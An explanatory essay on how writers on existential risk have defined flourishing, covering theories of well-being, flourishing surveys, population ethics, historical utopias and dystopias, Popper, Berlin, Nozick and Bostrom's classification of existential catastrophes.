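# Flourishing as a goal for the long-term future: how writers on existential risk have defined it

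## The flourishing of a person, a society and a future

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Most people in the field work on preventing such events, for example an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This work raises the question of what humanity should survive for. The usual answer is flourishing, but writers on existential risk have given that word several meanings, some of which are incompatible.

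The choice among them has practical consequences. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its topic page *Flourishing futures* suggests that how much effort we should put into reducing existential risk depends partly on how good the future would be if we survived. Someone who expects a mediocre future has less reason to protect it than someone who expects a superb one. The page also suggests that a clearer picture of good futures could help people recognise the worst failures short of extinction, such as a dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

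Writers on existential risk use "flourishing" to describe a person, a society or an entire future. A person flourishes when their life goes well. The flourishing of a society concerns its institutions and how its members treat one another. The flourishing of a future refers to the value of everything that happens from now on, perhaps over millions of years. One kind of flourishing does not guarantee another. A slaveholding city may contain many people whose lives go very well, but few of us would call it a good society. A just and happy society might die out within a century, and the future as a whole would then be worth little compared with what it could have been.

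### What makes a life go well

Philosophers mostly use the word "well-being" for the condition of a single life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines it as how well a person's life is going for that person. The words "for that person" distinguish well-being from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but not good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. The entry also explains that a philosopher might avoid "flourishing" here because the word can tilt the discussion towards natural teleology, the idea that each kind of living thing has a natural end which it can reach or miss.

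Aristotle is the central figure in the long history of that idea. His word for the best human life was *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" and sometimes as "flourishing". He defined it by asking what human beings are for. The University of Notre Dame gives the example of a knife, which is good if it cuts well, because cutting is what knives do. Aristotle thought the characteristic activity of human beings was exercising reason, so the human good was to exercise reason well, which for him meant in accordance with the virtues. He added the condition "in a complete life", since one good day does not make a person happy. Eudaimonia is therefore something a person does over a lifetime, and it has little to do with being in a pleasant mood.

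Critics of this argument think it confuses being a good human being with having a life that is good for oneself. One can admit that a virtuous person is a fine example of humanity and still deny that she is doing what is best for her, which might be to seek pleasure or power. But much of the *Nicomachean Ethics* consists of portraits of virtuous and vicious lives, which a reader may find convincing without accepting Aristotle's argument about function.

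Contemporary philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 division. According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Aristotle's view belongs to this third family. Some of his modern followers add that goods belong on the list because they perfect human nature.

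A hypothetical example shows how far these accounts disagree. Agnes spends forty years compiling a dictionary of a language that only a few hundred old people still speak. The work bores her on most days, her back hurts, and she has let her friendships go. She wants children to speak the language again far more than she wants comfort. Children at a school two valleys away do learn to speak it from her drafts, but nobody ever tells her.

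A hedonist will think that Agnes's life went badly, because the boredom and pain outweighed the pleasures, and the school adds nothing because it never affected her experience. A desire theorist can think it went very well, because her strongest desire, that children speak the language, was fulfilled, whether or not she learned of it. An objective list theorist finds a great deal of knowledge and achievement but almost no friendship, and has to decide how to weigh them.

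Suppose a doctor had offered Agnes, at thirty, a harmless drug that would make her contented for life and indifferent to dictionaries. The hedonist would tell her to take it. The objective list theorist would see a loss of knowledge and achievement that contentment may not make up for. The case is harder for the desire theorist, because the drug changes what Agnes wants, and the answer depends on whether her desires before or after the drug should count.

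Each account has awkward cases. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her ever knowing she was on it. He thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to actually do things. Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so we would probably value real activities for their own sake even if pleasure were the only good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this reply seriously and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine. Hedonism also has a problem with quantity. On Jeremy Bentham's simple version, which measures pleasures by their intensity and duration, an oyster with a faint flicker of pleasure and a long enough life ends up better off than a human being with eighty excellent years, a conclusion some people accept.

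Desire theorists avoid the experience machine objection, because a person who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But they have trouble with peculiar desires. Parfit described a free drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, this addiction makes a person better off. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. This version implies that a monk who was orphaned and has lived in the monastery since early childhood is best off staying there, even though he prefers to stay because he has no idea what life outside would be like. Another version appeals to what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. It implies that John Rawls's example, a brilliant mathematician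 who knows her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard, is best off counting them.

Someone who holds an objective list theory can call the grass-counting a waste. But they must also say that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them, which draws the accusation of élitism. Some philosophers accept the accusation and say that an élitist theory can be true. Others hold that goods like knowledge benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them.

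In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe that the three accounts currently give similar advice about how to help people, since money, education and health are useful on any of them. They regard this agreement as an accident of present conditions and expect it to end in a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings. Such a civilisation might fill the world with "happiness machines", their term for beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, that future could lack almost everything of value. If conscious experience is all that matters, a world of striving, friendship and art could be a terrible waste, because the same resources would have supported far more bliss.

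### What a survey can measure

Philosophers disagree about what flourishing is, but social scientists have still developed ways to measure it. The most relevant measure here comes from Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard. In *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017), he describes flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He argues that feeling satisfied is not enough, since a satisfied person may be utterly depraved or entirely dependent on narcotics. He proposes five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. He chose these because people generally regard them as ends in themselves and nearly everyone wants them. Financial and material stability is not an end in itself, but VanderWeele adds it as a sixth domain because the other five may not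 last without it. He acknowledges that flourishing includes more than these domains. A religious person, for instance, would almost certainly want to include communion with God.

The questionnaire has two questions for each domain, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate, for example, how satisfied they are with life as a whole and how often they worry about safety, food or housing. The Global Flourishing Study uses all twelve questions. Its first wave, conducted mostly in 2023, surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories, with samples meant to represent each population (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Flourishing Study*). The researchers plan to survey the same people every year until 2027. *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three waves are complete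 and a fourth is under way, and that the study, which later added mainland China, now spans about 64% of the world's population.

A person's score is the plain average of the twelve answers. Indonesia had the highest national mean in the first wave, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. They find the separate domains more informative. For example, people in richer countries tend to report less meaning in their lives. The economist David Blanchflower doubts that the domains are so separate, because he thinks many of the questions measure basically the same thing. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that the patterns differ too much between measures and between countries for that to be true.

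The study's working definition of flourishing also includes "the contexts in which that person lives", so it partly covers society as well as the individual. But VanderWeele and colleagues limited the twelve-question index to individual matters because cultures agree more about a good life than about the right kind of community or government.

VanderWeele's index is useful for finding out who is doing badly now, and in what respect, but it cannot settle what a civilisation should aim for. The answers are self-reports and mainly capture the subjective side of life, so the depraved but satisfied man in VanderWeele's own example could give himself a 10 for always acting to promote good. VanderWeele weights the questions equally for convenience, and admits that he has no clear way to weigh one domain against another. His test of whether something is nearly universally desired depends on what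 people want today, which is different from what is worth wanting, and it is no guide to what would be good for beings who do not exist yet and may be very unlike us. The index is also an average, so a world of ten thousand people and a world of ten trillion could both score 7.1, and somebody planning for the long-term future needs to know whether one of them is better.

### Adding up lives

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Suppose we could measure each person's lifetime well-being on a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all. One population has 1,000 people at level 2, and another has 100 people at level 10. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three kinds of view that bear on the choice between them.

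On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being. The large population comes to 2,000 and the small one to 1,000, so the large one is better.

On a critical-level view, a life adds value only by the amount that its welfare exceeds some positive level, and it subtracts value if its welfare falls short. If the level is 3, each of the 1,000 people falls short by 1, for a total of −1,000, while each of the 100 exceeds it by 7, for a total of 700.

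On a variable-value view, the value of a population depends on some combination of total and average well-being. One simple version multiplies the average by a number that grows with the size of the population but levels off, such as 100*n*/(*n* + 100) for a population of *n* people. This multiplier is 50 for a population of 100 and about 91 for a population of 1,000. When there are only a handful of people, it is close to *n*, so the population's value is close to its total well-being. As the population becomes enormous, the multiplier approaches 100 and the value depends almost entirely on average well-being.

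| View | 1,000 people at level 2 | 100 people at level 10 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | Large |
| Critical-level (level 3) | −1,000 | 700 | Small |
| Variable-value (levelling off at 100) | about 182 | 500 | Small |

The rows use different scales, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The two results that favor the small population also depend on the settings, so two people who hold the same kind of view can prefer different futures. With a critical level of 1, the large population scores higher, by 1,000 to 900. If the multiplier levels off at 1,000 instead, with the formula 1,000*n*/(*n* + 1,000), the large population scores higher by 1,000 to about 909.

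Each of these views has uncomfortable implications. On the total view, a million people at level 0.01 have a total of 10,000, which makes them better than both populations even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. A critical-level view avoids it, but in the example above it implies that 1,000 people existing is worse than nobody existing, even though all of them have lives worth living. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, similarly, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value. On a variable-value view, the worth of one more happy life depends on how many other people there are, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks a life's value depends only on the life itself.

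Adding up well-being can give the whole value of a future only if well-being is the only value, a claim philosophers call "welfarism". Anyone who thinks a universe containing one Vermeer and nobody to look at it is even slightly better than an empty one rejects welfarism. They may want a future to contain beauty or untouched nature for its own sake.

### Risk, expected value and lock-in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the use of "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Nobody can apply this definition fully without some view about which futures are good.

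No one knows which future we will get, so people who compare strategies use expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0 and that, if humanity survives, there is a 50% chance of a future worth 10, a 30% chance of one worth 40, and a 20% chance of one worth 100. The expected value given survival is then 5 + 12 + 20 = 37. This figure summarizes all three possibilities rather than the value of any one future, and it rises if the best outcome becomes more likely at the expense of the others. In MacAskill's 2025 model, "Flourishing" with a capital F is the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

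Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what numbers like 40 and 100 mean. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. In the example, a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the future worth 100 has an expected value of 50, which is more than 40. Someone who uses these numbers therefore has to prefer that gamble to a guarantee of the future worth 40, which many people will hesitate to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views do not allow such quantities, but they think a wide variety do.

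Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change certain values or institutions any longer. A world constitution that no later generation could amend would be a clear case. The first settlement of other star systems might also lead to lock-in. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and whoever held those resources might keep them. Lock-in need not be bad, since a permanent end to slavery would also count. But if a civilisation locked in a mistaken account of well-being, its descendants could discover the mistake and still be unable to correct it.

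## Before 2000: ideal societies and the flaws their authors missed

Long before anyone studied existential risk, philosophers and novelists described ideal societies that most modern readers would refuse to live in. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what society should aim for as AI advances, concludes from them that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants. Whether that follows depends on what was wrong with the old utopias.

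### Plato and More

Plato, in *Republic*, designs a city in which philosophers rule and a class of guardians defends them. Socrates, the main speaker, wants the rulers to breed guardians the way people breed hunting dogs, by pairing the best men with the best women as often as possible and rearing only the children of those unions. The guardians would resent this if they knew, so the rulers hold a rigged lottery, and the men who lose blame their luck. Officials take the babies to a communal nursery and make sure that no mother recognises her own. They "dispose of" defective infants in secret. Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant that the officials left these infants to die.

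Plato thought unity was the greatest good for a city, and that private families and property destroy it by giving people different things to celebrate and mourn. He argued that if nobody knew whose child was whose, every guardian would treat every other as a relative. He expected lawsuits and quarrels to disappear and the guardians to be happier than Olympic victors.

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in *Utopia* (1516) from the Greek for "no place", punning on "eutopia", a good place. A traveller, Raphael, describes an island without money or private property, where nobody is poor and the public hospitals are so good that the sick prefer them to staying at home. The islanders also need a permit to visit another town, and anyone caught twice without one becomes a slave. Adulterers become slaves too, made to work in chains like the others, and a second offence means death. The island has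 no taverns or hiding places, because "all men live in full view".

Both books present as merits things that modern readers object to. Plato compares the rulers' lies to medicine from a skilled doctor, and Raphael mentions the lack of taverns as one of the island's advantages. The designer of a new utopia may likewise notice its worst feature and approve of it, so checking for oversights might not reveal the problem.

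It is less clear that More himself approved. His narrator, who shares his name, says at the end that many Utopian customs seemed absurd to him, though he would like to see some of them at home. The Utopians allow that they could be wrong. When they thank God for the best government in the world, as they regularly do, they also ask him to show them a better one if it exists. But they punish with death anyone who discusses state affairs outside the official assemblies, so it is hard to see how they would learn of a better government.

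Later readers have accepted some of the ideas in these books. Plato opened public office to women, and More's island cares for labourers who are too old to work. This history therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Forethought's. A utopia designed today would probably contain some terrible mistakes alongside some good ideas, and its designers could not tell which were which. The harm from the mistakes would depend largely on whether people could still correct them.

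### Huxley, Orwell and Le Guin

After Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), in which America has peacefully become an egalitarian society, many writers published utopias. Some 200 appeared between 1887 and 1895, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*. Two world wars and the rise of totalitarianism made writers less optimistic, and the best-known imaginary societies of the twentieth century are dystopias. In the sense relevant to existential risk, a dystopia is a civilisation that lacks most of the value it could have had, even if its members are happy.

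The members of the World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are content. They have secure jobs, plenty of sex and a drug called soma that cures any low mood. They stay youthful until they die at about sixty. They have no parents, because technicians grow them in bottles and prepare each one for one of five castes. The technicians deprive the lowest castes of oxygen before birth to stunt their minds, and recorded voices teach all the children in their sleep to like the lives they will lead. The state has abolished marriage and religion, banned Shakespeare, and suppressed any science that might unsettle people.

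A hedonist who counts only the amount of pleasure and pain has to rate the World State very highly, probably above any society that has ever existed. John Stuart Mill's hedonism can avoid this conclusion, since he held that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others and that the judges should be people who have experienced both kinds, which hardly anyone in the World State has.

It is also hard to fault this society using a desire theory. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's ten Controllers, says that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. Someone who thinks only informed desires count could object that the citizens have never had a chance to want anything else. Lenina Crowne, a contented young woman who works with the embryos, might have wanted love and poetry if she had grown up with them. But that Lenina would have been a very different person, and it is not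 obvious that her wishes should decide what is good for the actual one. Agnes's contentment drug raised the same difficulty.

Objective list theorists can condemn the World State in *Brave New World* more easily than other theorists can, because its citizens have pleasure but very little knowledge, achievement or deep attachment. But they must also accept that the lives of millions of cheerful people are going badly, even though those people would disagree.

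The World State's citizens cannot notice the problem themselves, because they can judge their lives only by their feelings and desires, and the state has adjusted both. If VanderWeele's researchers surveyed the World State, it would probably score higher than Indonesia on life satisfaction. The philosopher Toby Ord later called a society like this, which most of its members want, a "desired dystopia".

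Mond, however, sees the flaw. He has read Shakespeare and keeps a Bible in his safe. When John, a young man who grew up outside the World State, demands art, danger and the right to be unhappy, Mond agrees that people have lost these things but says stability was worth it. As evidence he cites Cyprus, which the Controllers once settled with 22,000 members of the top caste, who were left to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war.

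Oceania, the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), is plainly a dystopia. Its people are short of food and razor blades, the police watch them through screens in their homes, and Winston Smith, the main character, is frightened most of the time. His life goes badly on any of the accounts of well-being, as the Party intends. O'Brien, the official who tortures Winston, tells him that the Party seeks power for its own sake and is building the exact opposite of the pleasure-loving utopias that earlier reformers imagined. Still, Winston sincerely loves Big Brother by the last page, so even a regime that wants people to suffer can make a man stop objecting.

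In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a joyful and peaceful city depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy basement. If anyone cleaned or comforted the child, the city's happiness would end that day. Every citizen learns this in childhood. Most are horrified but eventually accept it, and a few leave the city for good. On the total view from population ethics, Omelas is an excellent society because the child's suffering subtracts very little from an enormous sum of wellbeing, but many readers think no amount of wellbeing could justify that suffering.

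Some dystopias are utopias with a hidden flaw, including the World State as most of its citizens experience it. But Oceania has nothing utopian about it, and in Omelas people know about the flaw and stay anyway. A civilisation that learned to detect hidden flaws could still end up like Oceania or Omelas, because people can be cruel or indifferent even when they know what is wrong.

### The experience machine

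John's complaint about the World State assumes that a life can lack something important even if the person living it never misses it. The best-known argument for that assumption is Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of made-to-order experiences. In his 1989 version, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, friendly aliens run the machines and everyone else has the same offer, so you don't need to stay outside to look after anyone.

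The argument goes as follows. Life in the machine can contain more pleasure than your real life would, so if hedonism is true, you would be better off plugged in. Most people would refuse. The best explanation is that being in touch with reality is good for a person, apart from how it feels. So hedonism is false, as is any other theory on which only mental states matter to well-being.

When Dan Weijers tested Nozick's original version of the experience machine in 2014, 84% of participants refused to connect. But about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story, worrying for example that the machine would break down. Others cited their responsibilities to other people, which are a separate matter from whether the machine would be good for them.

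Felipe De Brigard (2010) found a more serious problem when he asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When he told them that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, only 13% chose reality. When he gave no details about the life outside, people split about evenly. If contact with reality were as valuable as Nozick thought, far more of them should have wanted to leave. The likely explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% recommended the machine.

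Nozick's defenders have a good reply, which removes the choice and compares two finished lives. Roger Crisp (2006) describes one person who writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and another who has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Neither life is the status quo, yet the first still seems better. A hedonist has to call them equally good for the people who live them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, answer that the first person did more good in the world and that we mistake this for her being better off.

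The experience machine is weaker evidence than philosophers used to think, but Crisp's comparison still provides some support. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the example poses no problem for desire theories. If someone really wants to plug in, a desire theory seems to imply that she would be better off inside, and nearly everyone in the World State has desires of that kind. De Brigard's results suggest that contented citizens would defend the World State simply because they were used to it, but our own dislike of it may come partly from the same bias.

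### Popper against blueprints

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that trying to build a utopia was dangerous whatever the plan contained. He starts *Utopia and Violence* with reasoning that many people find obvious. We act rationally when we choose good means to our ends, so rational politics must first settle on a fairly detailed picture of the ideal state as its final end, and then work out how to get there.

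Popper objects that people can't use science to choose between final ends. Those with different pictures of the ideal state disagree much as followers of different religions do, and argument will not always settle their disagreements. The plan needs a fixed goal before it can begin, so each group has to convert its rivals or crush them. The work will also take a very long time, and people's ideas about what is desirable will change along the way. If the goal changes too, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction. The planners can keep the goal fixed only by suppressing criticism, so a well-intentioned plan ends in tyranny.

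Popper also argued that nobody understands a society well enough to foresee the effects of rebuilding it all at once, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains. When everything changes together, the planners can't tell which change caused which result, and once they have silenced their critics, they stop hearing about failures. If people don't fit the new institutions, the planners try to change the people, as Huxley's technicians do.

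Popper recommended piecemeal engineering instead, in which reformers pick a definite evil such as poverty or disease, change one institution, see what happens and adjust. He thought people could agree about evils more easily than about ideals, because they can meet and listen to those who suffer. Piecemeal reforms could still be ambitious. He supported a minimum income for everyone and saw no reason why an international police force should not work.

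One can accept much of this and still want a long-term goal. Popper assumes that a utopian has to keep the goal fixed, but a political movement could treat its ideal as provisional and proceed only by consent. Some goal may also be necessary. Forethought objects that solving problems one by one, as Popper and the futurist Kevin Kelly (with his similar idea of "protopia") propose, doesn't tell us how to rank many huge problems that arrive together. Its example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. A book from LSE Press likewise argues that eight billion people living unsustainably need to discuss what kind of world they want, and that Popper was wrong to reject large-scale social engineering.

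Popper's rule for ranking problems was to deal with the worst misery first. He held that suffering makes a moral claim on us that the happiness of someone already doing well does not. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about reducing misery ought to destroy the human race painlessly if he could. This may be unfair to Popper, who was proposing a rule for public policy rather than a complete ethics, but it does show that the rule cannot explain why human survival matters. His other principle, that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones, is harder to dismiss, and anyone who wants people today to make large sacrifices for the distant future needs an answer to it.

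It can also be hard to tell utopian engineering from piecemeal engineering. The Soviet collectivisation of agriculture, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says killed about 10 million people, now looks like a clear example of the utopian kind that Popper feared. Yet Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he was writing his main political books in the late 1930s and early 1940s.

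### Berlin on values that conflict

Popper believed that freedom, equality and happiness could not all be fully achieved together. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made a similar view central to his work, especially in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988).

Berlin starts from the fact that people value many things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy. Some of these conflict, and would still conflict if people had more wealth or goodwill. A judge cannot fully satisfy both justice and mercy when sentencing a guilty man. The weak will suffer if the strong are completely free, so protecting them means limiting that freedom. There is also no common scale for measuring how much liberty a given amount of equality is worth. A society that fully realised every value is therefore impossible in principle, however long humanity survives.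 Berlin also thought it dangerous to believe in such a society, because no sacrifice would seem too great for a perfect and permanent solution. He recommended uneasy compromises that people keep revising.

Ronald Dworkin gave the most direct reply, arguing that the conflicts come from defining the values badly. If liberty means doing whatever you like, a law against murder reduces it. If it means doing what you like while respecting other people's rights, the law does not reduce it, because nobody was ever entitled to murder. This argument is convincing for murder but less convincing for the judge, who may feel that he has lost something whichever way he decides.

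A simpler response is that we can aim for the best available future without expecting a perfect one. Berlin's argument allows this, but it makes possible futures harder to compare. There may be no answer to whether a very free society is better than a very equal one, even though both are clearly better than Orwell's Oceania. This is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate the expected value of the future, because they need to assign a number to each society. The conflicts between values that Berlin describes might matter less in a large civilisation, where one community could choose more liberty and another more equality.

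### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick built a theory on that idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the same book that introduced the experience machine. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and thinks it obvious that no single kind of society could be best for all of them.

Nozick then describes a thought experiment in which any world you imagine comes into existence with you in it. The other inhabitants have the same power, so any of them can imagine another world and leave. If you made yourself emperor, your subjects would soon leave. Nozick calls a world stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in, so a stable world has to offer each member a good deal.

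Real people can't create worlds, but they can form communities, so Nozick's framework is a society in which they may found, join and leave communities of any kind. No community may force its way of life on another, though it can be very strict with its own members. A group of adults could give up private property or live under monastic rules if they chose to. Nozick argues, much like Berlin, that not all goods can exist together in one place and, much like Popper, that nobody knows enough to design the best society in advance. He would rather let people try many designs and abandon the bad ones. Writers on the long-term future revived the framework in 2026.

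The framework works only if people can leave, and Nozick expects a central authority to protect that right. He admits that there are hard cases. If a village pays for a woman to train as a doctor because she has agreed to work there afterwards, and she then wants to leave, he does not say exactly what she owes. Someone may also never be able to use the right to leave if she has no savings, speaks only the local language and would be shunned by her whole family.

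Children do not choose the community they are born into. Adults could freely agree to live by the rules of Plato's guardians, but the infants in the communal nursery could not. Nozick says somebody must make sure children learn about the alternatives, and recognises that their parents may have joined the community precisely to keep that knowledge from them. If the authority insists on teaching the children, it overrules the parents' idea of a good life, but if it gives way, the children grow up like the monk who stays in his monastery because he can't imagine anything else.

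Outsiders have the least protection. In the thought experiment, someone whom nobody wants can imagine a world that welcomes her, but in reality every community may turn her away. Refugees and people who need a lot of care are the most likely to be rejected everywhere. Communities can also harm people who never joined them, by polluting a shared river or breeding a dangerous virus. The central authority can settle such disputes, but it needs considerable power to do so, which makes who controls it important to everyone.

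A defender of Nozick can accept all of this and add rules, such as compulsory education, public money for people who want to leave, and inspections of dangerous research. Each rule makes the framework more humane but less neutral, because the authority has to decide what children ought to know and which risks are acceptable. Even then, a right to leave may not be enough, since almost nobody would leave the World State if it were one community among many and opened its borders.

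## 2002–2015: defining a good future by what a catastrophe would destroy

Nick Bostrom's papers on existential risk begin with the ways humanity could lose its future, whereas Plato and More began with a picture of a good society. A reader has to infer from these possible losses what Bostrom thinks would make a future good.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls the worst level of harm "terminal", which includes some harms short of death. Severe brain damage or a life sentence is terminal for one person because it leaves her little chance of the life she aspires to. An existential risk threatens everyone with comparable harm. It could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

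The word "potential" lets Bostrom include disasters that people survive. He names four classes of disaster, partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. In a bang, humanity dies out suddenly, for instance from an engineered virus. In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value.

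Bostrom's best-known example of a crunch is Huxley's *Brave New World*. He worries that a world government with good enough surveillance or mind control could hold back human development for ever, whereas John, in the novel, misses art and danger. On Bostrom's classification, the World State would be a disaster even if its citizens' lives went well on every theory of well-being.

One of his shrieks begins when scientists copy a person's mind into a computer before anyone has built human-level AI. The copy makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to improve itself further, and soon has enough power to stop anyone else from doing the same. The posthuman world then reflects the preferences of one egoist. In another shriek, a world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions permits only a few of the good things that a posthuman world could contain.

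Bostrom admits that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, though he thinks some would count as shrieks on almost any reasonable view. He leaves open one case on which reasonable views disagree, a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today, this transition would be an existential disaster because it would come too late for nearly all of them. Someone who doesn't mind which people get to enjoy the future would call it a triumph.

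Bostrom's main example of a whimper is an evolutionary process. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than we do. Some of them, whom he calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things like play, which we value but which may not help them compete. Minds that put everything into growth would own more and more of the world, and unless somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists might die out. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but societies that refused to do this would outgrow the ones that did.

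Bostrom concludes that the only way to prevent this may be a "singleton", a world with a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. But he also says that a bad world government could lead to a crunch or a shriek. This is Nozick's difficulty on a larger scale, because an authority with enough power to protect the hobbyists would also have enough to cause such a disaster.

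Bostrom classifies catastrophes by how much of the future they destroy, and gives little weight to how terrible they are for the people who live through them. He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, though he agrees it would be extremely horrible. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar for existential risk too high, because suffering across the whole planet does not count if it stops short of extinction. That description isn't quite right, since a permanent tyranny would also count.

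### Technological maturity and the four classes of 2013

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) adds the word "desirable" to the definition of existential risk. Such a risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom calls this life "humanity", so our descendants could change so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens* without a catastrophe having occurred. He thinks that permanently ruling out such a change might be a catastrophe.

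He also replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, which a civilisation reaches when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. It could then presumably settle space with self-replicating probes and create digital minds, but it need not do either, as long as it could do so quickly and easily. Technological maturity is a level of ability, so a cruel civilisation could reach it too.

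| Class | What happens | Example | Do we need a view about value to recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses after a nuclear war and nobody ever rebuilds it | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines without consciousness replace human beings | Yes |
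| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile aliens conquer a flourishing civilisation | Yes |

Flawed realisation comes closest to the old worry about utopias with a hidden flaw. "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw, and "dismally" means that the civilisation achieves only a small part of its potential value. In the example of the unconscious machines, the economy might be enormous, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom also mentions a future full of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient. He doesn't say what the ingredient might be, and a hedonist would deny that there is one.

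A flawed realisation can also start well. Rival factions might reach technological maturity together, enjoy a short golden age, and then waste their resources on war or on a race to grab other star systems. Bostrom thinks we should pay little attention to how good things are just after technological maturity, because nearly all the resources a civilisation could ever use are very far away. Even at close to the speed of light, reaching 1% of them would take billions of years. He therefore considers a delay of several million years brief, and says that a temporary fall in people's welfare might be well worth a slightly more efficient use of resources later. This conflicts with Popper's view that no generation should suffer for the sake of later ones.

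We need a view about value to decide how bad extinction and stagnation are, even though both look like purely factual categories. If humanity abolished war and most diseases, stayed at roughly its present level of technology, and lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years, that would be permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. He estimates that digital minds spread across the reachable universe would amount to at least 10<sup>52</sup>. On the total view, if the lives were equally good, the peaceful Earth would achieve one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of the possible value. On a variable-value view in which value levels off as population grows, the peaceful Earth might be nearly as good as the digital future, since both populations are enormous.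 Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's case for giving priority to existential risk starts from the smaller of those two numbers, 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 10<sup>8</sup>, gives an expected gain of 10<sup>8</sup> lives, a hundred times the gain from saving a million people. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists.

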